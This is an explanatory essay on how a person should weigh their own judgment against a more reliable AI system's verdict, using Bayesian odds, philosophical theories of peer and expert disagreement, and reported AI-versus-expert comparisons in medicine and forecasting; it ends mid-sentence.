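# How to respond when a more reliable AI system disagrees with you

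## What does it mean to disagree with an AI that is usually right?

Disagreement with a source that is more likely to be right is a topic in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Most of the literature is about human sources, such as a doctor whose patient disagrees. AI systems now answer many kinds of question more accurately than the people who consult them, so the same problem arises whenever a person reaches one answer and the system gives another. The person must then decide what to believe and, usually, what to do.

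Suppose a user often answers yes/no questions about rental contracts, such as whether a tenant may leave early without paying a penalty. Over many such questions, the user has been right 70% of the time and an AI system 90% of the time, and the user knows both figures. Today the user reads a lease and concludes that the answer is yes. The AI answers no, so exactly one of them is right.

### The terms

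The AI's verdict is the answer it gives, with or without a stated confidence. The user's state of mind is better described by a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the tenant may leave thinks this is more likely than not but would not be very surprised to be wrong. Disagreement therefore comes in degrees too. A user at 0.7 disagrees sharply with a system at 0.1 and still disagrees with one at 0.55, although that system would also answer yes if pressed.

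Reliability is the share of questions of a given kind that a source answers correctly, here 0.7 for the user and 0.9 for the AI. Calibration is how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. If a source is well calibrated, the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. A source can be reliable without being well calibrated, or the reverse. If the AI attached 90% confidence to every lease verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated, but that figure wouldn't help the user identify the tenth of the verdicts that are wrong. A user who is right 70% of the time and always feels certain is moderately reliable but poorly calibrated.

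An epistemic peer is someone you judge to be as likely as you to be right about the question, and an epistemic superior is a source you judge to be more likely than you to be right. In both cases you must make the judgment before the dispute, because otherwise you could demote a rival as soon as they disagreed. The judgment can also be wrong. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes accounts on which an authority must actually be in the better position from accounts on which it is enough that the other person believes so, which would let a convincing charlatan qualify. This problem doesn't arise for the user with the lease, because the AI has the better record and the user correctly believes that it does.

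For Jäger, an authority must have a substantial lead in accuracy, while a superior needs only some lead. A source with 80% accuracy would be a superior for someone with 78%, but not normally an authority. A twenty-point lead is substantial. Jäger also ties authority to a domain, a time and a goal. A system that excels at leases may be poor at tax law, and it may lose its lead when the law changes. Someone who wants to understand tenancy law, not just get the right answer, may do better with a patient lawyer.

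Deference is adopting a source's verdict because the source gave it. If the AI points to a clause the user had skipped, and the user reads it and sees that it settles the matter, the user has changed their mind without deferring. An override is a decision to follow one's own judgment against the system's verdict.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Getting from a track record to a credence takes one piece of mathematics. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and a credence of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3. The rule is then

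odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Suppose a parcel arrives at your house on 10% of mornings. Your dog barks on 80% of mornings with a parcel and on 20% of mornings without one, usually because it has seen a cat. You are upstairs and hear barking. The odds of a parcel were 1 to 9 before you heard it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds are now 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Counting mornings gives the same answer. Out of 100 mornings, the dog barks on 8 of the 10 with a parcel and 18 of the 90 without one, so 8 of the 26 mornings with barking have a parcel. The barking is decent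 evidence because it quadruples the odds, but there is still probably no parcel.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again. If the courier's website lists a delivery for today, and such a listing is six times as likely on mornings with a parcel as on mornings without one, the odds go from 4 to 9 to 24 to 9, or about 73%. This works only if the new evidence is independent of the old, given whether there is a parcel. For example, if a second dog barks whenever the first one does, hearing it too should not change the odds.

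### Record, evidence and reasoning

The AI's 90% is an average, so it doesn't show where the AI's advantage comes from. The AI might have better evidence, such as a database of court decisions that the user has never read. It might instead reason better from the same evidence, by missing fewer cross-references in the same twelve pages. In a particular dispute, the side that reasons better may not have the better evidence. Suppose the landlord's agent told the user this morning about a side letter that removes the penalty. The AI still has the better record, and quite possibly read the lease better, but the user has the better evidence.

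Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on actual emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model worked from medical profiles and patient histories. It reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). These figures mostly measure reasoning from a written file. A doctor at the bedside also sees the patient's colour and hears their breathing, and anything the doctor observes that isn't in the file is evidence the model lacks.

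The average also depends on the mix of questions behind it. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, while others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the benchmark's organisers reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of data-series questions. On the questions from prediction platforms, an AI system had only just outranked the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. The organisers suggest that language models have a natural advantage at looking up large amounts of data and working out how often things happen. These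 rankings are uncertain, because the organisers extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024 and many of the margins of error overlap. Still, an AI system may well be better than a given forecaster at predicting next month's inflation figure, but closer to an equal at predicting whether a government will fall.

### Peers and superiors among current systems

The clearest case of AI and human experts performing almost equally well comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters it picks for their track records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question.

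The scoring rule shows how small that gap is. To score a yes/no question, divide the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiply the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A gap of 0.26 would result if the bots put 60% on the actual outcome and the professionals put 60.16% on it. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points, which corresponds to 60% against about 73%. By spring 2026 it had shrunk to 1.25. Wilson gives the summer result a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 times in 100. The result leaves no good reason to rank either team above the other, though it does not prove that they are equal.

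How bots compare with professional forecasters depends on which bots and which professionals are compared. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. So a top professional can reasonably treat the best bot team as a peer of the professional team, and any one bot as perhaps slightly worse than themselves. Someone with little or no forecasting record should regard that bot team as better than themselves.

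AI now diagnoses rare and confusing illnesses much more accurately than doctors do, at least when the doctors are generalists. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of a system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system runs a simulated panel of clinical experts that chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it revises its hypotheses as the results come in. 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, that the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On records of US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

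The two figures for doctors help distinguish the role of evidence from that of reasoning. Doctors scored 14 points higher with reference works, which are extra evidence, but still scored 47 points below the system. Some of that remaining gap must come from better inference and some from better choices about which evidence to collect, since the system orders its own tests. 박 also reports a weakness in the comparison: the doctors were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team. The study supports treating MAI-DxO as the superior of a lone generalist on baffling cases. It doesn't show how the system would compare with a specialist team, or how it would do on an ordinary sore throat, and Microsoft has only recently begun clinical studies with real patients.

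It also matters which AI one is disagreeing with. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared several systems with physicians on about 150 primary-care cases. For the choice of diagnostic tests and next steps, on a scale from 0 to 100, Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 90.3, OpenAI's GPT 80.5, Google's Gemini 72.1 and the physicians 66.9. All three models outscored the physicians, but the gap between Opus and Gemini was more than three times the gap between Gemini and the physicians. Opus received poor or very poor ratings on 4.7% of cases, Gemini on 14.0% and the physicians on 20.7%. A physician deciding how seriously to take a particular system therefore needs to know how that system performed, because the general finding that AI outscored physicians, though true in this comparison, doesn't distinguish between systems.

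### Confident tone and the two opposite mistakes

A human adviser often gives you more to judge by than a track record, since people who are guessing tend to slow down and qualify what they say. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that AI systems lack such markers of failure, because they show no hesitation or self-doubt and their reasoning is hard to inspect. This is too strong a claim about chatbots, which sometimes write that they are unsure. But a weaker version of the worry remains, because a language model can write a fluent, assured paragraph about a clause it has misread as easily as about one it has read correctly.

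Bayes' rule shows how much an AI's confident tone should count as evidence that it is right. Leaving aside the user's own answer, the AI's record on leases gives odds of 9 to 1 that a given verdict is right. If the AI sounds confident in 95% of both its right and its wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that it sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The ratio is then about 1.19, and a confident verdict has about a 91% chance of being right, up from 90%. A hedged verdict is far more informative. Its ratio is 0.05 / 0.20, or one quarter, which lowers the odds to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%, roughly the user's own level. A confident tone is weak evidence if the AI uses it nearly all the time, and finding out whether the AI hedges more often when it is wrong requires checking its hedges against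 the correct answers.

The user can therefore go wrong by deferring to an error or by rejecting a correct verdict. Lange describes the first as blind deference, which takes on a system's hidden errors, and the second as irrational scepticism, which throws away better judgments for worse ones. Over 100 leases, a user who always defers will make the AI's 10 mistakes, including some where the user's first answer was correct, while a user who never defers will make 30. Deferring is clearly better by that count, which weights all errors equally. When some errors do more harm than others, the best action can differ from the best belief.

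As Lange points out, a strong record can lead users to assume that the system has already accounted for whatever they know. The user who heard about the side letter may therefore not mention it, and wrongly accept a verdict reached without it. When a user rejects a correct verdict, the mistake is more likely to begin with rereading the lease. The user follows the same reasoning to the same conclusion and becomes more confident. But if they misread a clause the first time, they will probably misread it again the same way, so the second reading adds very little evidence.

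## How far should one move towards a source that is better than oneself?

The AI gets 90% of leases right, so somebody who had not read this lease would be correct to put the chance that the AI is right about it at 90%. The user, who is right 70% of the time, has read it and reached the opposite answer. That is some evidence that the AI is wrong, so the user should put the chance below 90%.

### From 90% to 79%

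Assume that the errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to go wrong on the leases the user misreads than on any others. Over 100 leases the two records then combine, on average, like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 63 | 7 |
| User wrong | 27 | 3 |

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the user and the AI agree whenever both are wrong. They disagree on 34 leases. The AI is right on 27 of those, or 79%, and the user is right on the other 7. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that the AI is right start at 9 to 1. The user disagrees with it 30% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, so the odds become 27 to 7. The figure is lower than 90% because the 34 disputed leases include 7 of the AI's 10 errors. If the two tend to get the same leases wrong, the figure is higher than 79%. With these records, it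 can't fall below 75% whatever the pattern of errors.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose there are four possible answers to how much notice the tenant must give, and each source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones. On the 3 leases that both get wrong, they now give different answers two times out of three. They therefore disagree on 36 leases in total, and the AI is right in 75% of these, the user in 19% and neither in 6%. If the answer is a sum of money, two wrong answers almost never match, and the figures are 73%, 19% and 8%. The AI is still nearly four times as likely to be right as the user, but the chance that both are wrong rises with the number of possible answers.

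### The equal weight view

The equal weight view, a well-known philosophical theory of disagreement, also recommends 79%, although its name suggests an even split. On this view, a peer's conclusion should count as much as your own, so a yes/no dispute with a peer leaves you at 50%. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, derives this from a more general rule. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right if the two of you disagreed. That probability is one half with a peer, as Elga defines the term, and 7/34 for the user facing the AI, which leaves about 79% for the AI's answer.

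A "prior" probability here is one that sets aside your detailed reasoning about the disputed question, even if you assess it after the disagreement, much as you can say what you think of a celebrity while ignoring the tabloids. The probability is also conditional on the circumstances of the dispute. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would expect the friend to be wrong in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, then when you disagree on a hot day you should be 80% confident that you are right. The user with the lease may likewise take into account that they were tired or that the scan was blurred. They may not include the chain of reasoning that led them to "yes", since assessing it would mean reopening the dispute.

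Elga treats each party's feeling of confidence as a circumstance of the disagreement. Suppose the user feels sure of 80% of their correct readings and 40% of their incorrect ones, whatever the AI answers. Feeling sure then doubles the odds in the user's favour from 7:27 to 14:27, which is a probability of about 34%. For the odds to be even, the user would have to feel sure nearly four times as often when correct as when incorrect.

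The main argument for Elga's rule concerns a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a close finish and disagree about which horse won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, both in this race and in each later one on which you disagreed. After a hundred such disputes, without having seen any official results, you could be almost certain that you had been right in most of them and were therefore the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, because you can't learn who made the mistakes just by comparing your answers with your friend's. This objection is usually called bootstrapping.

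When the other party is more reliable, the same argument counts against both moving too little and moving too far. After a hundred disputes with the AI, none of them checked, a user who had stayed at 50% each time could conclude that the AI has no advantage on disputed leases, while one who had dropped to 0% each time could conclude that the AI never loses a dispute. Both would have revised a checked record without any new evidence about who was right.

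### What one may use to judge the other side

Elga's rule depends on keeping the disputed reasoning out of the assessment. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, states this as a separate principle, which he calls Independence. Under it, you may not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion when judging how much a dissenting one is worth. Otherwise the user could argue that the tenant may leave, that the AI must therefore be wrong this time, and that its record is irrelevant. As Cohen points out in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, someone who could argue like that could dismiss any number of peers, or an expert in a field they know nothing about. This consideration is strong when the other party is more reliable than you, because a track record would be useless if every disagreement gave you grounds for ignoring it.

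But the principle may make it too hard to discover that a source is worse than you thought. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines a seminar in which another student strikes you as sensible at the first meeting. Over the term you often disagree, and the student's arguments and answers to objections seem weak to you. By the end you no longer regard the student as a peer. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable if the arguments really are weak, even though your only evidence comes from the questions in dispute.

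Christensen replies with an example. Suppose you know that your almanac is 98% accurate. So are 99% of all almanacs, but the other 1% come from a terrible publisher and are only 1% accurate. When a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one fact, your confidence in that fact should fall sharply, to about 60% if the almanacs answer yes/no questions. Then it contradicts yours on 16 more. Two good almanacs would almost never disagree 17 times in a row, so the stranger's is almost certainly a bad one, and you can go back to trusting your own, even about the first fact. You can conclude this from the number of disagreements and what you already knew about almanacs, without assuming that any particular entry is true.

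The same reasoning applies to the AI. Given their records, the user and the AI should disagree on about a third of leases, and the chance that they disagree on ten unrelated leases in a row is about 1 in 50,000. After such a run, the user should suspect that something has gone wrong. The AI may be applying another country's law, or the user may have been working from an outdated guide. Which is more likely depends on what the user knows apart from the ten disputes.

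The Independence principle doesn't settle how far to move. Christensen adds that you should move further when you have better independent reasons for thinking well of the other person, and further for a superior than for a peer, but admits that nobody has a general formula. The 27-to-7 calculation gives a formula for yes/no questions with a checked record, but many questions have no such record.

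### Spinelessness and lack of self-trust

Critics of the equal weight view say it would leave people with no convictions, because thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about nearly every interesting question in politics and philosophy, and anyone who gave them all equal weight would have to suspend judgment. Elga replies that we count fewer of our opponents as peers than it seems. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and whether rights are basic to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is. Elga thinks that if Ann sets aside the related questions too, she no longer has any definite opinion of Beth's reliability.

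Christensen isn't convinced by that last step, since Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks instead that the reason to give way weakens gradually as the dispute widens and there is less independent evidence about the other person. Kelly rejects the equal weight view but doesn't object to this consequence of it, because he finds it plausible that most of us are too confident about controversial matters.

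An AI's record on leases gives Ann little reason to defer to it about abortion, since nobody can check its answers about abortion without taking a side. On leases, where people can check the answers, the charge of spinelessness takes a different form, because the user changes sides instead of ending up with no opinion. They now think it 79% likely that the tenant must pay.

The second charge is that the equal weight view leaves too little room for one's own thinking. If 99 peers have considered a question, your own careful work counts for only a hundredth of the total. Elga accepts this, provided the others reached their views independently. If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you all get the same answer to a sum and you get a different one, you should become extremely confident in theirs. Your own opinion still has a visible effect when you disagree with a single superior. In the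 lease example, the user's reading lowers the AI's chance of being right from 90% to 79%.

### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly's main objection is that, under Elga's rule, the original evidence stops mattering once peers know each other's opinions. In one case, two peers study the same material, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, and they would do so whatever the material supported. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but both peers misjudge it, one reaching 0.7 and the other 0.9. They meet at 0.8, and two unreasonable opinions seem to have become a reasonable one merely because the peers shared them.

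On Kelly's total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and how others judged it. The peer who correctly arrived at 0.2 should move, but not as far as 0.5. To show why some movement is necessary, Kelly gives the example of a mathematician who has found a genuine proof. One colleague after another examines it independently and declares it unsound. Although every colleague is mistaken, the mathematician would be unreasonable to remain practically certain. As more peers weigh in, their opinions make up more of the total evidence and eventually outweigh the rest.

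Dissent from a superior should have a similar effect, with fewer dissenters needed. The larger the AI's lead in reliability, the more its verdict adds to the total evidence and the less the user's own reading of the lease can offset it. Still, on Kelly's view a user may reasonably stay somewhat above 21%, but only if they have read the clause correctly.

Christensen answers that responding correctly to a disagreement is only one part of being rational. The two peers who ended at 0.8 responded properly to each other's opinions, but they had already misjudged the original evidence, so their final belief is still faulty. Cohen's objection concerns the peer who judged the evidence well. That peer may favour 0.2 over 0.8 only if they have evidence that the other person reasoned badly, and in a dispute between peers they have none apart from the disputed reasoning. Kelly would therefore let a revision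 depend on a fact that the peer's evidence doesn't reveal, although Kelly agrees that revisions should follow the evidence.

Kelly thinks that seeing correctly what the evidence supports gives you a reason that a mistaken person lacks. When you recognise that a clause supports "yes", you are also justified in believing that it does, whereas someone who misreads the clause only seems to have that justification. Kelly concedes that the two may feel the same, which limits what the user can do with the view. The user read 7 of the 34 disputed leases correctly and misread the other 27, so if they keep their own answer every time, believing that they have seen the point, they will be wrong 27 times. If something distinguishes the 7, such as an unusual feeling of certainty that has a good track record, under Elga's rule the user can already take it into account.

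### Steadfast views

On steadfast views, you may keep most or all of your confidence when a peer disagrees. Some philosophers say you may give your own judgment extra weight because it is yours, and the horse-race argument is strongest against this view. A better defence starts from the idea that the same evidence can permit more than one credence. Suppose your credence is 0.7 and a peer's is slightly lower, and each of you recognised all along that the other's credence would also be reasonable. Kelly asks why meeting each other should require either of you to change your credence.

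Cohen answers that two credences can be equally reasonable without being equally accurate, where accuracy means closeness to 1 for a true claim and to 0 for a false one. If you have no reason to think your credence is more accurate than your peer's, you have some reason to expect that moving towards theirs will make yours more accurate. Someone who never moves must think either that disagreement is not evidence or that one may ignore evidence. The case for moving is even stronger with a superior, because you can see directly from the record whose answers are more often true.

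Steadfastness can still be reasonable when the disagreement comes from a difference in standards. *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors* (Frances, 2012) describes jurors who have seen the same evidence and reasoned without error, but who disagree because some care most about avoiding false beliefs and others about not missing true ones. Frances isn't sure what such jurors should do. A better record at answering questions doesn't obviously make a source a better judge of how cautious to be.

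### Experts and gurus

So far the user has known only the AI's answer. If the adviser states a probability, one might simply adopt it. Elga calls an adviser you treat in this way an expert. Write P for your own probabilities and P′ for the adviser's. You treat the adviser as an expert if, for any claim H,

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

That is reasonable only if you trust the adviser's judgment completely and know nothing relevant that the adviser doesn't. Suppose a weather forecaster you trust completely puts the chance of rain at 5%, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5%. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, perhaps 60%. Elga calls an adviser you treat in this way a guru. If X is your extra information,

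P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

The lease with the side letter is an example. The user should consider what the AI would conclude if it had the letter, and can often find out by showing it the letter.

The guru formula also explains the 79%. Suppose a well-calibrated AI is 90% confident that the tenant must pay, but doesn't have the user's answer. The user, who has a 70% record, has read the same lease and answered "yes". If the AI took that answer into account, and its errors were independent of the user's, its odds that the tenant must pay would fall from 9:1 to 27:7, or about 79%. The user who arrives at 79% is treating the AI as a guru, with their own first opinion as the extra information.

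Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely right outside idealised examples. You would stop trusting even an excellent forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants, and you can never be quite certain that you have picked a good adviser.

### Why averaging misleads

The equal weight view is usually applied to credences by averaging them, and Cohen extends this to superiors by giving the better source a larger weight. Averaging goes wrong when each person has evidence that the other lacks. Suppose you and a colleague both start with a credence of 0.5 that a painting is a forgery. Your colleague tests the pigment and moves to 0.9. You independently examine the signature and move to 0.6. The average is 0.75, so averaging would make your colleague less confident that the painting is a forgery, even though the signature is evidence that it is.

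Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying instead. If the two credences are p and q, both people should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

For credences of 0.9 and 0.6, this is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. In odds, 9 to 1 times 3 to 2 is 27 to 2. Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when the combined credence is higher than either of the originals, as it is here. No weighted average can produce synergy.

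In the lease dispute, the user has a credence of 0.7 that the tenant may leave, and the AI has a credence of 0.1. Multiplying the credences and normalising gives 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21, which matches the figure already derived from the track records. A plain average gives 0.4, though weighting the AI more heavily could bring it down to 0.21. But if the two agree on another lease, with credences of 0.7 and 0.9, multiplying gives about 0.95, while no weighted average can exceed 0.9.

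The multiplying rule assumes that both people start at 50%. Otherwise it double-counts what they both knew at the outset. If each knows only that 10% of such paintings are forgeries, the rule lowers their credence in forgery from 10% to about 1%, though neither has learned anything. The rule also gives too extreme a result when the two credences rest on the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues offer it as a rule of thumb, and regard full Bayesian updating on the other person's credence as the correct standard. But averaging can also fail when evidence is shared. Christensen imagines being 0.92 confident after allowing for the chance of a mistake, then learning that a peer with the same evidence reached 0.91. This close agreement makes a mistake less likely, so confidence should rise above 0.92, whereas averaging would lower it.

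Another problem with averaging is that the result can depend on the order in which you learn things, as *What is the "Equal Weight View"?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) shows. In one example, two people have different credences about a pair of connected claims. If both first learn that one claim is true and then average their credences in the other, they arrive at about 51%. If they average everything first and then learn that the same claim is true, they arrive at about 59%. They have the same information either way, so at least one of the results must be wrong.

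Multiplication has a clearer rationale for opinions about chances, such as how often a bent coin lands heads. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), multiplying these opinions in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. If you have seen 3 heads in 4 tosses, a friend has seen 5 heads in 8 different tosses, and neither of you initially favoured any bias over another, multiplying your probability for each possible bias by your friend's gives what one person would think after seeing 8 heads in 12 tosses.

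### When a superior disagrees and one may stay put

Frances argues that a person can sometimes stay confident in a belief even when people they recognise as superiors disagree. In the main example, you believe a claim, and a poll shows that of 2,300 people better placed than you to judge it, 2,200 agree with you, 50 disagree and 50 are undecided. You then meet a dozen more superiors who know about the poll and still reject the claim. You may reasonably conclude that the dozen have made a mistake, since the alternative is that 2,200 others did. In a simpler case, 200 people add up a column of numbers and 192 of them, including you, get 540. A friend who is clearly better at arithmetic than you gets 530. Frances sees no good reason for you to become appreciably less confident in 540.

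In these cases you aren't relying on your judgment alone. With the lease figures, suppose two other people with 70% records have read the contract independently and agree with the user. Three readers with that record together give odds of about 12.7 to 1 for "yes", against the AI's 9 to 1 for "no", so "yes" is the better bet, at about 59%. It would take six such readers to outweigh an AI that was right 99% of the time, and more if they tended to make the same mistakes. Frances accepts that the size of the lead matters. If the lone dissenter were the greatest mathematician of all time and everyone else was dim, the verdict on the arithmetic case might change. The examples therefore apply to a user who has a good deal of independent support, but not to one who has read the lease alone.

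Frances's own principle gives the same result. A disagreement should make you significantly less confident only if it provides new evidence of a mistake that is at least comparable in force to the evidence you already have. A dozen dissenters add little to a poll of 2,300. But the verdict of a source with a 90% record is stronger evidence than one reading by someone with a 70% record.

In another of Frances's examples, six friends split a $289 restaurant bill. You get $48 each and Joe, who is normally as good at this as you, gets $46. If you worked it out quickly in your head, you should suspend judgment. If you did the division carefully on paper and know that you are sober and alert, you may keep your answer even though Joe also seems to have been careful, because you know more about your own state than about Joe's. Christensen discusses a similar case and finds it compatible with the Independence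 principle. Careful checking makes an ordinary slip very unlikely. The remaining explanations are odd ones, such as drunkenness or a practical joke, which you can rule out more easily for yourself than for somebody else.

Joe is a peer, so the example doesn't show that one may keep one's view when a superior disagrees. It applies to AI when the user has a better method than the AI's. A person who divides a bill with a calculator and checks the result is right far more than 90% of the time, so an AI that is right 90% of the time at division would not be their superior on that question. A user who reads leases with 70% accuracy has no such method, and ordinary slips remain the most likely explanation of the dispute. Knowing that one is sober also helps less when disagreeing with a machine, because its odd failures have other causes. It would help more to notice, for example, that the uploaded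 file contained only the first eight of twelve pages.

Finally, Frances suggests that meeting a dissenter may tell you nothing new if you already knew that some of your peers disagreed with you. The user knew that the AI would disagree with them on about 34 leases in 100, but not that this lease would be one of them. When they learn that it is, their credence that the tenant may leave falls from 70% to 21%.

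## Should the AI's verdict replace one's own reasons or be added to them?

The user reached 79% by combining their own reading of the lease with the AI's verdict. Some philosophers think the user should leave that reading out. On the preemption view, an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons, so you don't weigh the two together. On the total evidence view of authority, the verdict is a strong reason that you weigh together with your own. Kelly's total evidence view of disagreement is a separate thesis, though on both views your original evidence still counts.

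### From laws to beliefs

The preemption view comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Linda Zagzebski, who applied it to belief, gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry or fear a fine. As Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the driver is still aware of these reasons but doesn't weigh them when deciding what to do.

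Raz thought that an authority is normally legitimate if you will comply better with the reasons that apply to you by following its directives than by working from those reasons yourself. Zagzebski applies this idea to belief. She thinks you should treat somebody as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out yourself, or that the resulting belief is more likely to survive your own careful reflection. Jäger divides Zagzebski's view into two demands, that you adopt the authority's belief or credence and that you replace your own reasons with the single reason that the authority holds it. A user could adopt the AI's belief or credence and still keep their own reasons.

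Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but argues that the analogy with law is limited. A law that everybody must drive on the left can create a duty nobody had before, but an expert's statement can only pass on good reasons the expert already has. If the AI's "no" comes from a misread clause, it gives the user a misleading reason, and the user can't tell this from the verdict alone.

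Keren's case for preemption starts from how we criticise people. If you advise a friend to take a virologist's word on something, you can't also fault the friend for not weighing all the evidence. Keren thinks trust works the same way, because trusting somebody means seeing a reason not to take certain precautions. Parents who fill the house with hidden cameras don't trust the babysitter. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so you can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. Keren's argument also leaves open whether complete trust is rational, and settling that requires evidence about how well people do when they trust others.

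### The track record argument

Raz tried to show that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, using what philosophers now call the track record argument. Suppose you know that you are wrong more often than the authority on a range of questions. On each question you first make up your own mind, then give the authority's answer some extra weight if it disagrees with yours. Raz says that in the cases where you end up with the authority's answer, your rate of mistakes falls to the authority's. In the cases where you still contradict it, your rate stays at its old, higher level. He concludes that you can match the authority's accuracy only by adopting its answer every time. Raz assumes that you have no other relevant information.

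The lease figures support this. Out of 100 leases, the user and the AI are both right on 63. They disagree on 34, and the AI is right on 27 of those and the user on 7.

| What the user does in the 34 disputes | Leases right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 90 |
| Sides with themselves in a random half | 80 |
| Always sides with themselves | 70 |
| Sides with themselves in exactly the 7 where the AI is wrong | 97 |

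Raz understates the harm of random overrides. The user is normally wrong on 30% of leases, but on 79% of disputed ones, because most of the user's mistakes lead to a dispute. A correct override fixes one error and an incorrect override adds one, so overriding improves accuracy only if the user is right in more than half of the overridden cases. A user who can't tell which disputes they are right about will be right in about a fifth of them.

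Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on rats and people. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%, people who try to predict the next flash tend to guess green about 75% of the time, while rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People who guess at random in these proportions would be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because they can't tell which flashes will be red.

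Lackey objects that you can follow an authority every time without letting its verdict replace your reasons, because you could weigh the two and find that the verdict always outweighs your reasons. Lackey is right, and the user with the lease is an example. Odds of 9 to 1 for the AI outweigh odds of 7 to 3 for the user in every dispute, so a user who weighs both will give the same answers as one who lets the AI's verdict replace their reasons, and will also be right 90% of the time.

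Lackey also thinks some policies do better than always following the authority. A user could follow it except when they know it is wrong, when they are certain it is wrong, or when they find its answer highly doubtful. An exception for knowledge can't lower the user's accuracy, since nobody can know something false. But users have no separate way to check whether they know something, and someone who has misread a clause may well think they know what it means. The exceptions for certainty and doubt help only if the user is usually right in the cases where they apply.

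### When the user is better on some questions

Suppose the user's 70% record covers two kinds of lease. A fifth of the leases have a plainly worded break clause, which lets the tenant end the contract early. The user gets 95% of these right and about 64% of the others. The user can tell which kind a lease is before seeing the AI's verdict, and the AI gets 90% of each kind right.

Out of 1,000 leases, 200 are plain. The user and the AI disagree on 28 of these, and the user is right on 19. They also disagree on 312 of the other 800, but the user is right on only 51 of those. If the user overrides the AI in the 28 disputes about plain leases and follows it in the rest, 910 answers are correct, compared with 900 if the user always follows the AI.

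This gain is real, but it disappears if the user also overrides the AI in about 15 typical disputes about the other leases, which is fewer than one in twenty of them. It also depends on the AI being no better at plain leases than at hard ones. If the AI gets 97% of the plain leases right but still only 90% of all leases, the same policy lowers accuracy to 89.6%. Leases that are easy for a person will often be easy for the AI too, so the user would need to know the AI's record on those leases in particular.

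A general rule lies behind these figures. Give each source's answer the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

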